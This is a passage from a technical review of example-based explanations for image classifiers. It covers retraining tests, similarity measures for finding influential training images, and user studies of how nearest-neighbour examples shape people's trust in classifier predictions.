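To test a whole group of neighbours, the engineer could remove the curled-up cats nearest to the dog and retrain the network several times, then repeat the process with the same number of randomly chosen cats removed instead. If the dog's classification improves only after removing the nearest cats, they probably contributed to the error.

Vasudevan and colleagues ran a removal test on the closest possible neighbours, exact copies. They found that 797 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images were also in the training set, always with a different label. They removed the copies from the training set and retrained two networks. Accuracy on these images, measured by the official labels, rose from 26.9% to 40.2% for a ResNet-50 and from 42.5% to 45.1% for the large Vision Transformer.

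The copies probably caused some of the errors, but most of the errors remained. The ResNet made 18% fewer errors on these images, and the Transformer made less than 5% fewer. Vasudevan and colleagues give no range for repeated runs, and the Transformer's improvement is only about 21 images, so it may be due to chance. Many of the images showed several objects or dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, and both networks had other training examples that could lead them to the same answer. Even an identical training image with the label that the network outputs didn't necessarily cause the error.

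Vasudevan and colleagues also looked up the ten nearest training images for some errors involving misleading context. For a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the network classified as a shovel, all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. This suggests that the network relied on the position and setting, but they did not test this by adding similar pictures of hammers to the training data or removing the shovels. They found the neighbours using features from the network before its final training on ImageNet, so the neighbours may differ from those in the finished classifier.

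An engineer can also test a diagnosis of class confusion by improving the boundary between the classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (*PCNN*, 2023) did this without changing the original classifier, which recognised 200 bird species with 85.83% accuracy. For each of the ten most probable species, they took the training image of that species closest to the test image in feature space. A second network estimated how likely the two images were to show the same species, and they multiplied this estimate by the classifier's probability for that species. Choosing the species with the highest product raised accuracy to 88.59%.

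The second network learned from pairs of pictures showing either the same species or different ones. In the best version, the different-species pairs used species to which the first classifier had assigned relatively high probability. When Nguyen and colleagues used random species instead, the combined accuracy was lower, at 86.55%. Training on the probable alternatives thus removed more errors than training on random species, which is fairly good evidence that class confusion helps cause the errors. However, the paper reports accuracy over the whole test set, so it isn't clear whether the corrected errors were mainly those with split probability vectors.

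A convincing test of both diagnoses would try each repair on each kind of error, which the retraining experiment with DAUC did not do.

### Tests of similar examples

When retraining takes too much computation, an engineer has to choose a similarity measure without directly testing the causal explanations it produces. Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures against three minimum requirements, using six datasets of images, text and tables. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs.

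The randomisation test ranks the training examples by similarity to a test input, once using the trained network and once using a network with random weights. If the two rankings are much the same, the similarity measure doesn't depend on what the network learned. The same-class test requires the most similar training example to belong to the class that the network predicts for the test input. The same-subclass test uses a network trained to distinguish two groups, which are made by randomly merging the original classes. It requires the most similar training example to come from the same original class as the test input.

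The table gives results for six of the measures, with average success rates in the last two columns. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which uses both class tests, puts the chance level at $1/C$ for $C$ equally common classes, or 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
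| Distance between last-layer features | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of features from all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Estimated influence | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The distance and the cosine of last-layer features passed the randomisation test, as did all five measures based on gradients. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests.

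The estimated influence did badly because it ranked a few training examples with very large gradients as most relevant to many test inputs, whatever their class. The cosine similarity between gradients avoids this by ignoring their length. But the same-class and same-subclass tests measure whether an explanation seems plausible to people. A strange-looking example may still have had the largest effect on the network, and none of the tests involves retraining the network to check this.

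The tests are also poorly suited to explaining errors. The nearest training images to photograph E, a dog classified as a cat, were dogs that the network had also classified as cats. These neighbours are informative, but they fail the same-class test because their label, "dog", differs from the predicted class, "cat". The same-subclass test uses only correct predictions, so it excludes errors.

None of the 14 measures compares probability vectors directly. The closest is the cosine between residuals, which is one factor in the cosine of gradients for a single softmax layer. Hanawa and colleagues found that this cosine alone performed at about chance level on the same-subclass test. It could not have done better, because with two classes every residual has the form $(-a, a)$ or $(a, -a)$, so the cosine is always 1 for two examples with the same label and −1 otherwise. The result is therefore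 little evidence of how well full probability vectors would work with ten or a hundred classes.

### How examples affect people's judgement

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing a photograph's nearest neighbours helps people predict when a classifier will be right. The classifier sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball. The 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the network's features.

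The two groups did about equally well in the first block. In the last block, the group with neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 results correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for the other group, a statistically significant difference. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so the group with neighbours did only slightly better than someone would by always predicting success, which requires no understanding of the network.

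The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller with ordinary photographs.

Examples can also make errors look more acceptable. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people a network's classifications of handwritten digits. Some saw the three nearest training images with their labels, and others saw three unrelated digits. People who saw the training images rated wrong classifications as more correct on a scale from 1 to 5 (1.82 compared with 1.62 in one experiment, and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in another). Ratings of correct classifications hardly changed.

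Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same effect in an earlier study in which 6 of 30 classifications were wrong. The neighbours probably made the errors easier to understand. If a 6 classified as a 0 appears next to training zeros that look like sixes, the mistake seems reasonable. But people were rating whether the answer was correct, and the neighbours led them to rate wrong answers as more correct. The effect was small, and most people still recognised the errors. The neighbours did not change people's trust in the system as a whole, but a higher error rate reduced it.

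Almost everyone can read digits, so these participants could check the answers. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compared ordinary digits with digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants did not know, and people struggled to use the examples with the unfamiliar script. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane instead chose examples that show the typical features of a class. People judged the network's answers more accurately with these than with ordinary nearest neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds instead of 15.7. Such examples help people spot errors by showing what a class should look like, but they are weaker evidence of which training images the network treats alike.

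Nguyen and colleagues tested whether showing rival classes makes people less trusting. They asked 60 people to accept or reject bird-species predictions, half of which were wrong. One group saw five training images of the predicted species. The other saw one image from each of the five most probable species. The probability vector determined which species appeared, and the feature vectors determined which image was used for each.

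| | Predicted species only | Five probable species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw examples of only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the errors, probably because similar birds seemed to confirm the answer. Seeing examples of rival species led people to reject more errors, but also more correct predictions. The experiment had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether either set of examples was better than none.

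The advantage of showing rivals also depends on how common errors are. The classifier was 88.59% accurate on the full test set, not 50%. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on the full set, those who saw only the predicted species would be right about 83% of the time and those who saw the rivals about 76%. Showing the rivals would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the predictions were wrong. It could still be worthwhile when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, or when another detector has already selected the doubtful predictions.
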